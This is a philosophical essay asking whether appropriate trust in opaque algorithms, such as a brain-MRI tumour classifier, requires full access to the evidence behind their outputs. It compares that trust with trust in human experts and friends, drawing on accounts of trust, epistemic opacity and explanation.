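# Does trust in algorithmic decision-makers require full access to the evidence behind their outputs?

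## Trust, reliance and the question about evidence

People regularly act on conclusions they cannot check. Patients accept diagnoses, courts consult scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, and banks turn down borrowers on a program's recommendation. Many of these conclusions now come from algorithms that even their developers cannot follow step by step. Some philosophers hold that nobody should trust such a system without access to the evidence behind its outputs. Others answer that the public has never had such access to the reasoning of doctors or engineers, yet trusts them, often with good reason. The dispute is about when trust is appropriate, not when people feel it.

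After months of headaches, a woman has an MRI scan of her brain. A neuroradiologist, a physician who specialises in images of the brain and spine, reads the scan and reports a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes that surround the brain. The hospital also runs the images through a classifier, a program that gives a diagnostic label and a probability, and it returns "meningioma, 94 per cent". The patient now has to decide about surgery, but she cannot follow how either reading was reached. She sees only patches of grey where the neuroradiologist sees a mass pushing on the tissue beside it, and all she sees of the classifier's work is the label and the probability.

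The case is realistic. According to *The Diagnosis a Reporter Leaves Unspoken* (2026), a paper on automated tumour reports, radiologists look at an image roughly every three to four seconds and take about 11 minutes to read and dictate one brain MRI. The patient learns little of what happens in those 11 minutes. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe Neuro-VL, a model they trained at the University of Michigan on nearly a million brain studies from 450,000 patients. In the developers' own tests, it did better than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 16 of 17 combinations of task and dataset. Besides classifying, Neuro-VL writes whole reports, answers questions and gives a rationale in ordinary language. That rationale may not match the computation behind the answer, so the bare classifier, which gives the patient no reasons,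 is a clearer test case.

### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Baier (1986), in the influential essay *Trust and Antitrust*, described it as A trusting B with some valued thing C. The patient trusts the neuroradiologist to tell her what is on the scan. She need not trust him to pick a surgeon, and she would hardly trust him to mend her car, an example from Durán and Pozzi (2025) in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Dormandy (2020), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on trust and knowledge, also lists two-place trust, where one person simply trusts another, and one-place trust, which is a trusting temperament. She sets both aside, partly because people who trust someone for knowledge always trust them for something in particular.

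The third place, what someone is trusted to do, determines what would count as evidence. If the patient trusts the neuroradiologist to identify the mass correctly, the evidence is the images and how he read them. If she trusts him not to play down bad news, she would need to know something about him, which the images can't show her.

Baier's main distinction is between trust and reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform or, in a formula Dormandy takes from the philosopher Richard Holton, to work that supposition into one's plans. People rely on chairs and on the weather, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out, but most philosophers would not call either of these trust. Relying on a person is not always trust either. Baier's example is Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him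 as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Baier also describes customers who keep buying from a shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They still rely on the shop, though they may no longer trust anyone in it. On Baier's account, they have stopped relying on another person's goodwill, and only someone who relied on goodwill can be betrayed.

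Dormandy makes the same distinction in terms of expectations. One can expect *that* a partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does after a late evening, without expecting it *of* him, since it may not be his turn. On most philosophical accounts, trust involves the second sort of expectation, which carries a claim on the other person. The patient expects that the neuroradiologist will be right, and she expects of him that he will look carefully. If he misses the tumour because he was half-watching a football match while dictating the report, she can reasonably feel betrayed. If the classifier misses it because she moved her head in the scanner, she has had bad luck, and any complaint she has is against the hospital or the developer.

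On this strict reading, it may be a mistake to speak of trusting a classifier. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this to medicine, arguing that if trust requires the trustee to have the right motives, AI systems do not seem to be appropriate objects of trust. In ordinary speech, however, people say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or that they do not trust the robot vacuum cleaner, and Viehoff (2023) starts from the observation that nobody finds such remarks hard to understand. Philosophers also disagree about whether goodwill distinguishes trust from reliance even between human beings, since people seem to trust strangers without presuming goodwill.

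The question about evidence matters more if "trust" covers several attitudes, each with its own conditions. Reserving the word for Baier's relation would leave that question unanswered, because the classifier would be ruled out for having no motives, regardless of what the patient could see of its workings.

### Felt trust and appropriate trust

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts (the trustor), while trustworthiness is a property of the person or system being trusted (the trustee). Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, although she was not trustworthy. Conversely, prejudice about a speaker's race or gender leads people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it.

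A further question is whether Alemi's patients were wrong to trust her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust *well-grounded* when the trustee is in fact trustworthy, and *justified* when it is rational, for instance because the trustor has good evidence for it. A patient who met Alemi in a consulting room and had no hint of the forgery arguably had justified trust that was not well-grounded. Someone who picks a doctor by coin toss and happens to get an excellent one has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

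Appropriate trust here means trust that the trustor has good reason to hold. It is closer to justified than to well-grounded trust, and it differs from trust that someone merely feels. A calm voice or a well-designed screen can make the patient more confident in a reading without giving her any reason to think it correct. Computer scientists draw a related distinction based on whether trust succeeds. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) takes the goal of trust to be anticipating what a model is supposed to do, and calls trust *warranted* if it achieves this goal and *unwarranted* if it does not. Whether trust is appropriate depends instead on the reasons the patient has when she decides, even if the reading later turns out to be wrong.

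### Affective, cognitive and epistemic trust

*Affective trust*, the kind Baier described, rests on confidence in the trustee's goodwill or care. The patient has it if she is confident that the neuroradiologist wants no harm to come to her. Her grounds will be whatever signs she has of his attitude towards his patients.

*Cognitive trust* rests on an evidence-based belief that the trustee is competent and reliable. Durán and Pozzi give the standard medical example that people count on physicians because physicians have been through medical school and can apply what they learned there. Durán and Pozzi classify this as reliance and argue that full trust needs something more, such as responsibility or goodwill. People can have the same attitude toward a machine if test results provide evidence of its competence and reliability.

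*Epistemic trust* is depending on someone else for a belief or for knowledge without having checked the grounds oneself. A patient who believes she has a meningioma because the neuroradiologist told her so trusts him in this way. According to Dormandy, people also trust one another for evidence and understanding.

A patient often holds all of these attitudes towards one doctor: she thinks he means well, thinks he knows his job, and believes what he tells her. But she can also hold some without the others. She may find him brilliant but cold, or be sure of his kindness but doubt his eyesight. She may also respect his record but not believe she has a tumour until a surgeon has taken a sample. She then has cognitive trust in him but withholds epistemic trust on this point. Since the attitudes have different grounds, a missing piece of evidence could undermine one without affecting another.

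### The argument and the parity challenge

We can now state the case against trusting systems such as the classifier precisely, using K to stand for any one of these kinds of trust.

1. Trust of kind K is appropriate only if the trustor has full access to the evidence behind the output.
2. Users of opaque algorithms lack that access.
3. So trust of kind K in opaque algorithms is inappropriate.

Full access means, roughly, that the trustor has and can assess everything that bears on whether the output is correct, along with the process that produced it. An algorithm is opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. But K stands for a kind of trust, so each kind gives a separate argument, and premise 1 may be true for one kind and false for another.

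Several authors hold views close to premise 1. von Eschenbach (2021) argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that transparency is necessary for trust. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that a doctor needs sufficient reason to believe that an AI system is epistemically trustworthy, and that opacity directly undermines that reason. Neither claim is quite as strong as premise 1, which requires full transparency. Durán and Pozzi stress that transparency comes in degrees, so anyone who defends a lower requirement would have to say how much access is enough and why.

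The case for access to evidence is easiest to see where accuracy alone is plainly not enough. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that labels people as criminals from facial traits such as the curvature of the mouth, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. Even if that figure is correct, it would be outrageous for a judge to send someone to prison on the strength of it. Durán and Pozzi use the example to show that trust takes more than reliability. It also shows why access to evidence matters, because a defendant who saw only the verdict and the accuracy figure would not know that the program works from faces, and so could not raise this objection. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, describes a less visible problem of the same kind, in which a program that never receives an applicant's race may combine factors such as postcode and university in a way that amounts to judging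 by race. These examples give the people affected a strong reason to want *some* access to what drives an output. It is less clear whether they support a demand for full access, since a single fact about the face-reading program is enough to condemn it.

Premise 2 is less contentious, at least for deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. According to Durán and Pozzi, complete access to such a network would require someone to halt it at a moment *t*, know the value of every variable, work out its state at the next step, *t* + 1, and reconstruct its state at the step before, *t* − 1. They conclude that no person or group of people can do this. Making a network public does not remove the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues have published Neuro-VL's code and weights online, but a patient who downloaded them would be no closer to following how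 the model processed her scan.

Critics therefore mostly target premise 1. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, denies that epistemic trust in AI-based science needs full transparency, and points out that some uncertainty about conclusions is also unavoidable in wholly human science. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, grants that explainability, the capacity of a system's outputs to be explained to people, is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but argues that those kinds do not suit AI and that the kinds that do suit it don't require explainability. Robertson (2025) continues the debate in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, siding with Baron, who thinks that a sound inductive basis can make trust in unexplainable systems appropriate, against Ning Fan, who thinks that their opacity makes such trust inappropriate.

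The parity challenge also targets premise 1, by applying it to the neuroradiologist instead of the classifier. Patients lack full access to the evidence behind their doctors' conclusions too. Ross calls any specialist's evidence and reasoning a genuine "black box" to nearly everyone else. A doctor can explain a good deal, but the patient would need something like the doctor's own training before the reasoning became fully transparent. So if premise 1 is true of trust of kind K, it is as inappropriate for the patient to trust her neuroradiologist in that way as to trust the classifier.

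Earlier writers had mostly compared algorithms with ordinary people, who can usually give understandable reasons for their ordinary decisions. Ross compares algorithms with experts, which makes the challenge harder to answer because experts often cannot give reasons that a lay audience understands, and people still defer to them when the stakes are highest.

A defender of the argument can reply in at least three ways. She can accept that patients' trust in doctors is also misplaced, but she must then explain how anyone is to live when so much of modern life depends on deferring to experts. She can give up premise 1 for the kind of trust in question, but any objection to trusting the classifier must then rest on something other than the patient's lack of access. Or she can restrict premise 1 to algorithms and name the difference that justifies the restriction. She might argue that a second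 neuroradiologist could go over the scan with the first and dispute his reasons, whereas for very complex models, as Ross concedes, there may be nobody who understands what each item of data contributed to the result. But premise 1 as worded concerns the trustor's own access, and a colleague's ability to check the reading doesn't give the patient access to the evidence.

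## What full access to the evidence would mean

Suppose the patient asks the hospital for full access to the evidence behind her diagnosis. The records office could give her a disc with every image from the scan, which would be full access in one sense. She still would not know how the neuroradiologist or the classifier got from the images to "meningioma", how often either is right, or whether anyone had a motive to slant the report. She might have meant any of these by "evidence", and having one does not give her the rest.

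Her request also doesn't specify who needs access. She is the decision subject, the person being diagnosed, but the surgeon also has to trust the reading before he operates, and an auditor might examine the classifier without meeting her. The patient can't judge whether the mass on the images fits the report, as the surgeon can, or compare thousands of past labels with what surgeons later found, as the auditor can.

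She could in principle train as a neuroradiologist and read the scan herself, but that would take many years, and she has to decide about surgery this month. She might want the reasons before she agrees to the operation, or only the right to ask for them later. A man who arrives at the hospital with a stroke has no time to hear the reasons first, but he could still use the right to ask for them afterwards. The patient also has to say whether she wants everything that bears on the diagnosis or just enough to tell whether it is sound, which took only one fact in the case of the program that labelled people as criminals from their faces.

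Taking the most demanding option each time gives a *strong access thesis*, on which trust is appropriate only if, in practice and before she acts, the trustor herself has and can assess all the output evidence and the reasoning that led from it to the output. This is a detailed version of premise 1 of the argument against opaque algorithms. A *weak access thesis* relaxes some or all of these requirements. One example is that trust is appropriate only if some expert could, on request, get enough evidence and reasoning to judge whether the output is correct.

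The patient's trust in her neuroradiologist fails the strong test because she cannot assess his reading, but it passes the weak one because a colleague could go through the images with him. Her trust in the classifier also fails the strong test, and whether it passes the weak one depends on what "enough" includes. Any neuroradiologist can compare the label with the images, but perhaps nobody can follow how the classifier arrived at the label, so her trust may fail the weak test if the expert has to do both.

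So the parity challenge, which puts doctors and algorithms in the same position, counts against the strong thesis but may not refute a weak one. Anyone who holds that opacity makes algorithms less trustworthy than doctors will have to adopt a weak thesis and defend its details.

### Opacity to someone, at some time

Philosophers have mostly approached access by defining what it is to lack it. The standard definitions come from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009). A process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if knowing all of those elements is "impossible, given the nature of X".

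On the first definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it may become transparent to the same person once she has learned more. Essential opacity depends instead on what she is capable of learning. The neuroradiologist's reading is opaque to the patient today, but much of it would become transparent to her if she trained as a neuroradiologist.

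Because the definition requires knowing "all" the relevant elements, a process is as opaque to someone who lacks one element out of a thousand as to someone who knows none. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, since two people can know different amounts about the same process. Humphreys allows for this in a footnote and leaves the reader to define partial and full opacity.

It is harder to say what counts as epistemically relevant. Humphreys says this depends on the kind of process. One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it so trivial that it could be left out. He notes that philosophers have long debated whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. The same disagreement underlies the dispute about trust. If test results could give the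 patient good reason to believe the label, she might need to know very little about how the classifier works, and calling it opaque does not settle how much she needs to know.

Humphreys held that computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because the computations are so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand" them. "In practice" is weaker than "impossible, given the nature of X", and speed seems a poor reason for either. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) objects that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. This objection bears on the observation in Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering, and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) that neither users nor engineers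 can survey the steps to a language model's output in real time. That is true, but most trustors care about whether somebody could survey the steps later and make sense of them.

The distinction between ordinary and essential opacity is most useful for asking who has access. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, uses it to separate two situations that feel the same to the person using an instrument. A biologist may not understand her microscope, but somebody in her research group or the wider community does. With many AI applications, nobody does, including the developers. A weak access thesis can distinguish these situations, but the strong thesis cannot, because the user lacks access in both.

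In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) accepts that simulations are opaque because they include too many computations, but argues that Humphreys's definition of opacity is too narrow. Creel examines what else there is to know about a program besides the steps it ran.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel begins with scientists who worry about programs they cannot check. At the Large Hadron Collider, algorithms keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that the detectors register each second, and some physicists have called the prospect of using a less transparent method for this "a nightmare". They want to catch errors and learn some physics from what the program selects. Creel argues that they could be asking for any of three kinds of knowledge.

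*Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

For the scan classifier, functional transparency would mean knowing the rule that leads from patterns in the images to "meningioma". Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. The developers know the learning algorithm because they chose it, but they may have no usable description of the learned one. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors on scans with known diagnoses. Structural transparency would mean understanding how the layers, the weights and the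 surrounding code work together to produce a label. Run transparency would mean knowing what happened when the system processed this patient's scan. Neither the learned rule nor the code would reveal that a technician had uploaded someone else's images, or that the software had dropped the last few slices.

Creel gives real cases of the same sort. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, and nobody could find that fault by reading the program. US courts use risk scores that draw on a defendant's prior arrests, even though the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. To see the problem, a defendant would have to know how the data were collected, which Creel counts as part of run transparency.

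A person can have one kind of transparency without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same mathematical function in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists hadn't known about. Cosmologists knew which function the packages were meant to compute, but not how the code computed it.

These levels help answer the question "access to what?", but only for experts. Creel sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or from a user's lack of training. A developer could have all three kinds of transparency, and the patient would be no better off until somebody explained the results to her. The levels also have rough counterparts in the neuroradiologist: the method he learned, the way he puts it into practice, and what he did on a particular run, including whether he was half-watching football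 while he dictated that afternoon. The comparison is plausible because Creel draws on the same ideas about computation that David Marr used to describe human vision.

### Hard cases

The definitions are harder to apply when someone has all the evidence and still cannot explain an output. Neuro-VL's weights are public, so a person with a scan could in principle trace every operation. Creel grants that this is a real possibility for smaller networks, but adds that the person still would not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

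In an example Koskinen describes, Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, colourful printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Brown's group suggested that the patch was more salient to the networks than any real object, but according to Koskinen it is not entirely clear why the patch worked.

On Humphreys's definition, a network with public weights is fully transparent to someone who has traced every operation if the relevant elements are the individual multiplications and additions. If they include what those operations have to do with tumours, the network is as opaque to him as it was before. The second reading seems closer to what a trustor needs. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the habit of equating being able to see a system with knowing how it works.

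The four-colour theorem in mathematics is a different sort of case. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a finite list of cases and having a computer work through them. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, the list has more than a thousand subcases that nobody could in practice construct without a program. Appel and Haken write that nobody can check the proof's correctness without a computer. Anyone may inspect any individual step, though no person goes through all of them.

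In *The Four-Color Problem and its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the Appel–Haken proof was not a proof in the traditional sense, because the result of a well-designed experiment filled a gap in it. If he was right, mathematicians who accept the theorem rely partly on evidence about computers and programs. A computer scientist who heard Haken present the proof at Yale writes in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that no human can check it because it relies on computer checking. On the strong access thesis, then, nobody's trust in the proof is appropriate, including Appel's and Haken's. A weak thesis that requires access to any step on request would allow trust in the proof.

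Every step of the proof and the network is open to inspection, but both have far too many steps for a person to check. Creel imagines someone printing out the thousands of cases in a computer-aided proof and going through them line by line, which for some programs could take longer than a human lifetime. If a reader could finish and found every step valid, she would know that the theorem is true, because the steps are the evidence for it. If she checked every operation in the classifier and found no mistake, she would know that the network gives "meningioma, 94 per cent" for this scan, but not whether the patient has a meningioma. The operations are evidence of what the network computes, and inferring a tumour from that result requires further support. Someone could therefore have full access to a classifier's process but little of the evidence for its output.

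The last hard case is the human mind. The patient remembers that her headaches began in March and can recall a particular morning, but she cannot observe how her brain stored the memory or tell whether it has since altered the details. The neuroradiologist sees a mass against the surrounding membrane, but he cannot watch his visual system pick it out from the grey, or list which of the thousands of scans he has read taught him to notice it. As a post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes, many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us even though we can track what goes in and what comes out. By Humphreys's definition, these processes are opaque even to the person whose brain carries them out. A person could report every reason he is aware of and still leave out most of the process, so the point does not depend on experiments about how accurately people report their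 reasons.

Some philosophers use "opaque" for a different lack of self-knowledge. A review of Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes people's access to their mental states as transparent if they can know they are in those states without relying on background knowledge, such as knowledge of their circumstances or recent behaviour. This concerns whether the neuroradiologist can tell *that* he believes there is a tumour. He might know this immediately without knowing how his visual system produced the belief.

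A defender of the strong thesis can fairly answer that it concerns trust in others, and that nobody has to trust her own memory in that sense. But the thesis still requires the neuroradiologist to provide the process behind his output, and he can't, because he doesn't have access to it himself. The defender could ask instead for his reasons, such as the position of the mass and the way it presses on the tissue beside it. He can give those, and another specialist can check them against the images. But that is a weaker demand than access to the process, and it raises the question of whether someone could give similarly checkable reasons for the classifier's label.

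### Explanation as a search

Asking for reasons assumes that the person who has them can convey them. The obvious obstacles are dishonesty, lack of effort, knowledge that is hard to put into words, and a listener who knows too little. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) removes all of these in a formal model and finds that explanation can still fail for lack of time.

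Truong and colleagues picture a person's knowledge as a network, with concepts as points and links between concepts that fit together. To explain a concept the listener lacks, the explainer has to find a concept they both have and show a path from it to the new one. He tries one concept at a time, and each attempt takes effort from both people. If one connects, both receive a fixed benefit. In their example, an engineer has to explain a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to a doctor. He might do well to start with the medical practice of seeking second opinions. If he starts with the mathematics of optimisation, the conversation may end before he reaches a concept the doctor knows.

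The assumptions are generous. Both parties are honest and want the explanation to succeed. The explainer can express everything he knows, and the listener understands him perfectly and accepts any connecting path, however long. Both know how many concepts the explainer has, and every concept in his network links directly to every other, so no early choice can lead him into a dead end. But neither knows which concepts they share, or how many.

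If the explainer has *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 300 concepts, that is about 27 attempts if 10 are shared and 150 if one is. An explainer who knows more concepts therefore takes longer to explain something if the overlap stays the same size.

Two rational people may not keep going that long. Suppose they begin by thinking that every amount of overlap, from none to total, is equally likely. The first attempt then has an even chance of success. The chance falls to a third after one failure and a quarter after two, because each failure makes a small overlap more likely. If an attempt is worth the effort only when its chance of success is above three tenths, they should give up after the second failure, even though the next concept might have connected.

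In a simulation by Truong and colleagues with 300 concepts and an expected overlap of 10, however, prospects improved at first for people who were fairly sure of that figure, because each failure removed a wrong candidate without changing their estimate much. Their prospects still declined eventually, but later than they would have with less confidence. In such a case, people who stop whenever the next attempt isn't expected to be worthwhile in itself would stop too early, since it may be worth making a few poor attempts to reach better ones. The main result still holds because prospects do not improve forever.

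Truong and colleagues sometimes describe the result as showing that explanation can be impossible. In their model, though, the network is finite and fully connected, so a search with no time limit would always find a shared concept if there was one. This practical limit is a reason not to require that the trustor have the reasons before she acts, but it doesn't rule out requiring access in principle. Success in the model still takes far less than full access, since one connecting path is enough and the listener need not check it. If honest people who are short of time can fail to achieve even that, the strong thesis requires something that few patients could ever get from any specialist.

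Trust is not necessarily appropriate when explanation fails, because a user can also reject the output, as Truong and colleagues recognise. They call trust an inferior substitute, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust cannot adapt it to a new case or pass it on properly. Their model shows why people who want to use expert conclusions will often have to do without an explanation. Whether the patient then has good reason to believe the neuroradiologist or the classifier depends on what else she knows about them. In their model, explaining means giving reasons to accept a claim, which is not always the same as saying how the claim came about.

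The model fits the neuroradiologist better than it fits the classifier. He cannot put some of what he knows into words, but he has concepts such as "mass" and "membrane", and he can try one after another until the patient follows. Truong and colleagues suggest that machines meet their ideal conditions quite well, since a machine has no incentive to withhold information and can articulate what a human expert would leave tacit. But a bare classifier contains only weights, and the search for common ground cannot begin until somebody works out which of them, if any, correspond to concepts a doctor would recognise.

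## Affective trust and access to motives

A patient could understand her neuroradiologist's whole explanation and still wonder whether he cares what happens to her, and affective trust depends on the answer. Karen Jones gave an influential account of affective trust in 1996, which Hieronymi (2008) quotes and discusses in *The Reasons of Trust*. For Jones, to trust someone is to be optimistic that her goodwill and competence extend to the matter in hand, and to expect her to be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". A patient who trusts her neuroradiologist in this way thinks that he reads scans well and wishes her well, and expects her reliance on what he tells her to matter to him.

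Katherine Hawley proposed a different account in 2014. According to Viehoff's summary in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), one person trusts another when she believes that he has a commitment and will meet it. She distrusts him when she believes that he has the commitment but chooses not to rely on him to meet it. If he has no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. The patient may be sorry that the neuroradiologist did not call her at home on Sunday, but she has no grounds for distrust unless he had committed to calling.

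Hawley's and Jones's accounts differ over what the patient has to know about the person reading her scan. On Hawley's account, she needs to know that he has undertaken to read it carefully, which goes with his job, and she needs some reason to expect that he will. She doesn't need to know whether he does it out of kindness, pride or habit. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) takes a similar view of trust in officials, treating it as mainly a judgement about what commitments they have and whether they fulfil them. On Jones's account, the patient also needs some reason to think well of the scan reader's motives.

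The accounts disagree about an example that Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they may find him reliable, but they have no reason to think he means them well. On Hawley's account, at least in Viehoff's summary, they could still trust him to treat them fairly, because he has a commitment to do so as their employer and will keep it. Anyone who denies that this is trust must think that motives matter.

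### The argument for access to reasons

Potter's example suggests an argument that affective trust requires more than good results. Affective trust is confidence in someone's goodwill, so it is appropriate only if the trustor has good reason to believe in that goodwill. Since whether someone acts from goodwill depends on why he acts, the trustor needs evidence about his reasons. A perfect record won't provide that evidence, because the sexist employer may have one too.

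The argument is strongest in moral matters, where how and why someone acts can matter as much as whether the result is right. A judge who passes the correct sentence because he dislikes the defendant's accent has still wronged the defendant, who would need to know the judge's reasons to find that out. Such cases support von Eschenbach's claim, in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, that transparency is necessary for trust.

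But having evidence about someone's reasons differs from having full access to the evidence behind his output. The images and the neuroradiologist's reading of them could look the same whether he took care because he was worried about the patient or because he knew a colleague would audit his work. Her evidence of his goodwill might be that he stayed an hour late to go through the result with her, which has no bearing on whether the mass is a meningioma.

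A defender of full access could reply that it covers the whole process behind an output, which sometimes includes motives. If a clinic pays a doctor for every operation that follows from his reports, the fee may lead him to report a tumour when the scan is unclear. A patient with full access would see the fee's effect. This is a good reason to make doctors declare their conflicts of interest, but she could learn about the fee from a public register without being able to read a scan. Full access to one report would also show her only what influenced him when he wrote it, and she wants to know whether he will take the same care next year, when he is tired and finds her difficult.

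Evidence of goodwill is also never complete, because people act from mixed motives and are often unsure of their own. If affective trust were appropriate only with complete access to motives, nobody could appropriately trust their spouse. As Ryan reads Jones, goodwill has to be prominent among a person's reasons but need not be the only one, so the patient doesn't have to rule out that the neuroradiologist is also motivated by money.

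### Trust that resists evidence

Some philosophers hold that affective trust is partly a matter of not going by the evidence. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, quotes Judith Baker's 1987 description of trusting a friend accused of a crime. Other people see evidence against her, but the person who trusts her does not count it as evidence. Baker insists that he is not refusing to look at the facts. He believes that some explanation will clear it all up.

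Jones makes a related point, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the optimism involved in trust "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another". When a friend he trusts is an hour late, a person thinks of the traffic. If he immediately concludes that she has no regard for his feelings, he already distrusts her.

If trust works like this, asking for evidence may damage it. In an example of Hieronymi's, two people agree to meet for dinner and plan an event. One of them then hears that the other's friends are all going to her favourite restaurant to celebrate a promotion. He doubts that she will keep the appointment, but he goes anyway and tells her about his doubts when she arrives. Hieronymi thinks that she would be less impressed that he overcame the doubt than concerned that he had it. A request for proof would presumably be worse. A man who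 goes through his wife's phone every week learns a lot about what she has been doing, but he has probably harmed their relationship. One reason, according to Simpson (2023) in *The Value of Trust*, is that trusting a person is a way of showing her respect.

This is a serious objection to requiring full access between friends, but it does not show that people are right to resist evidence whenever they trust someone. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist without a medical qualification, and her patients may well have explained away her mistakes in the way Baker describes.

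### The accused friend

Simpson uses the case of an accused friend to illustrate what H. J. N. Horsburgh called the "dilemmas of trust". Suppose a woman has kept a charity's accounts for years. The charity discovers that someone used her login to move £20,000 into an account in her name. She says she did not take the money and asks a friend of twenty years to believe her. He once watched her drive back across town to return an extra £10 she had been given in change.

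A friend may be right to believe a treasurer accused of stealing when a stranger would not, and he need not ignore any evidence to do so. Suppose that incriminating records like these are 50 times as likely to turn up if a treasurer is guilty as if she is innocent. A stranger who thinks that one treasurer in a hundred would steal should put the chance of her guilt at about one in three. If twenty years of knowing her have given the friend good reason to start from one in 10,000, he should put it at about one in 200. Both give the records the same weight, but they reach different conclusions because he knows more about her.

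To other people he may look just like the person in Baker's example, confident that there is an innocent explanation. But his confidence should have limits. If a recording of her planning the transfers then turned up, and such a recording was 10,000 times as likely to exist if she was guilty as if she was innocent, he should be about 98 per cent sure that she did it.

Someone who would go on believing her even then must have other reasons. Perhaps she would be heartbroken if he doubted her, or he thinks that friends should stand by each other. Hieronymi argues that such considerations can show that trust is valuable, but that nobody can trust another person for those reasons, because they have no bearing on whether that person is telling the truth. They can still be reasons for him to give her the benefit of the doubt, pay for a lawyer and sit beside her at the hearing. But Hieronymi points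 out that an accused friend also wants to be believed. If he can't believe her, his loyalty may still be admirable, but it doesn't make it appropriate to trust her word.

Jones would disagree with part of this, because she denies that trust entails belief, partly so that trust can be justified where belief is not. An example from Richard Holton supports her view. In a drama class, a student stands in the middle of a circle with her eyes closed and lets herself fall backwards for the others to catch. According to Holton, she can decide to trust them while being very unsure that they will catch her. He thinks people can also decide to trust a friend's word and come to believe it as a result.

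Hieronymi answers that falling is an action, which the student can perform for the good of the class. But a man who noticed that he believed his friend only because he had decided to trust her would see that his belief had no support and, if he was rational, would lose it. This seems right about the accused friend, however one describes the drama class, because she is asking him to believe something, and his wish to be kind does not make it more likely to be true. Simpson accepts that one kind of trust goes beyond the evidence, but argues that trust should normally follow the evidence.

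So appropriate trust can survive strong evidence about a particular claim, because evidence about the person counts too. The friend can have that evidence without seeing the bank records. The patient met her neuroradiologist last week, if at all, so she has no twenty-year history with him to weigh against a report that he skims his scans. She also doesn't owe him the loyalty that might lead her to stand by him anyway, and he shouldn't take offence if she asks for a second opinion, which is ordinary in medicine. She can find out what his profession requires of him more easily than what he feels about her, so Hawley's account may suit her situation better than Jones's.

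### Goodwill and the classifier

The patient has too little evidence of the neuroradiologist's goodwill, but according to Ryan, the classifier has no goodwill at all. He holds that people who trust someone are confident in that person, believe them competent and are vulnerable to their actions. They also expect the person to act out of goodwill or obligation, and may feel betrayed if the person fails them. Ryan thinks the first three conditions can hold for AI, but that AI cannot betray people or wish them well because nothing matters to it. Developers might program something that works like a motive or imitates concern, but the system would feel nothing for the patient. He concludes that people can only rely on AI, not trust it.

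The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a future car with a robot chauffeur. In his example, he needs to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani says he would feel let down, but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot's program left it no freedom to do otherwise.

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Depending on one another makes people vulnerable, and trust helps them overcome this because the people they trust can respond to it. A babysitter may be more careful because she knows the parents are counting on her. A narrow AI system, which does only a limited range of tasks, cannot respond in this way, so trusting it does not serve this purpose. Al concludes that people should direct their trust to those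 who can respond to it and whom they can hold responsible. He allows that animals and institutions could also be responsive, so he does not reserve trust for human beings.

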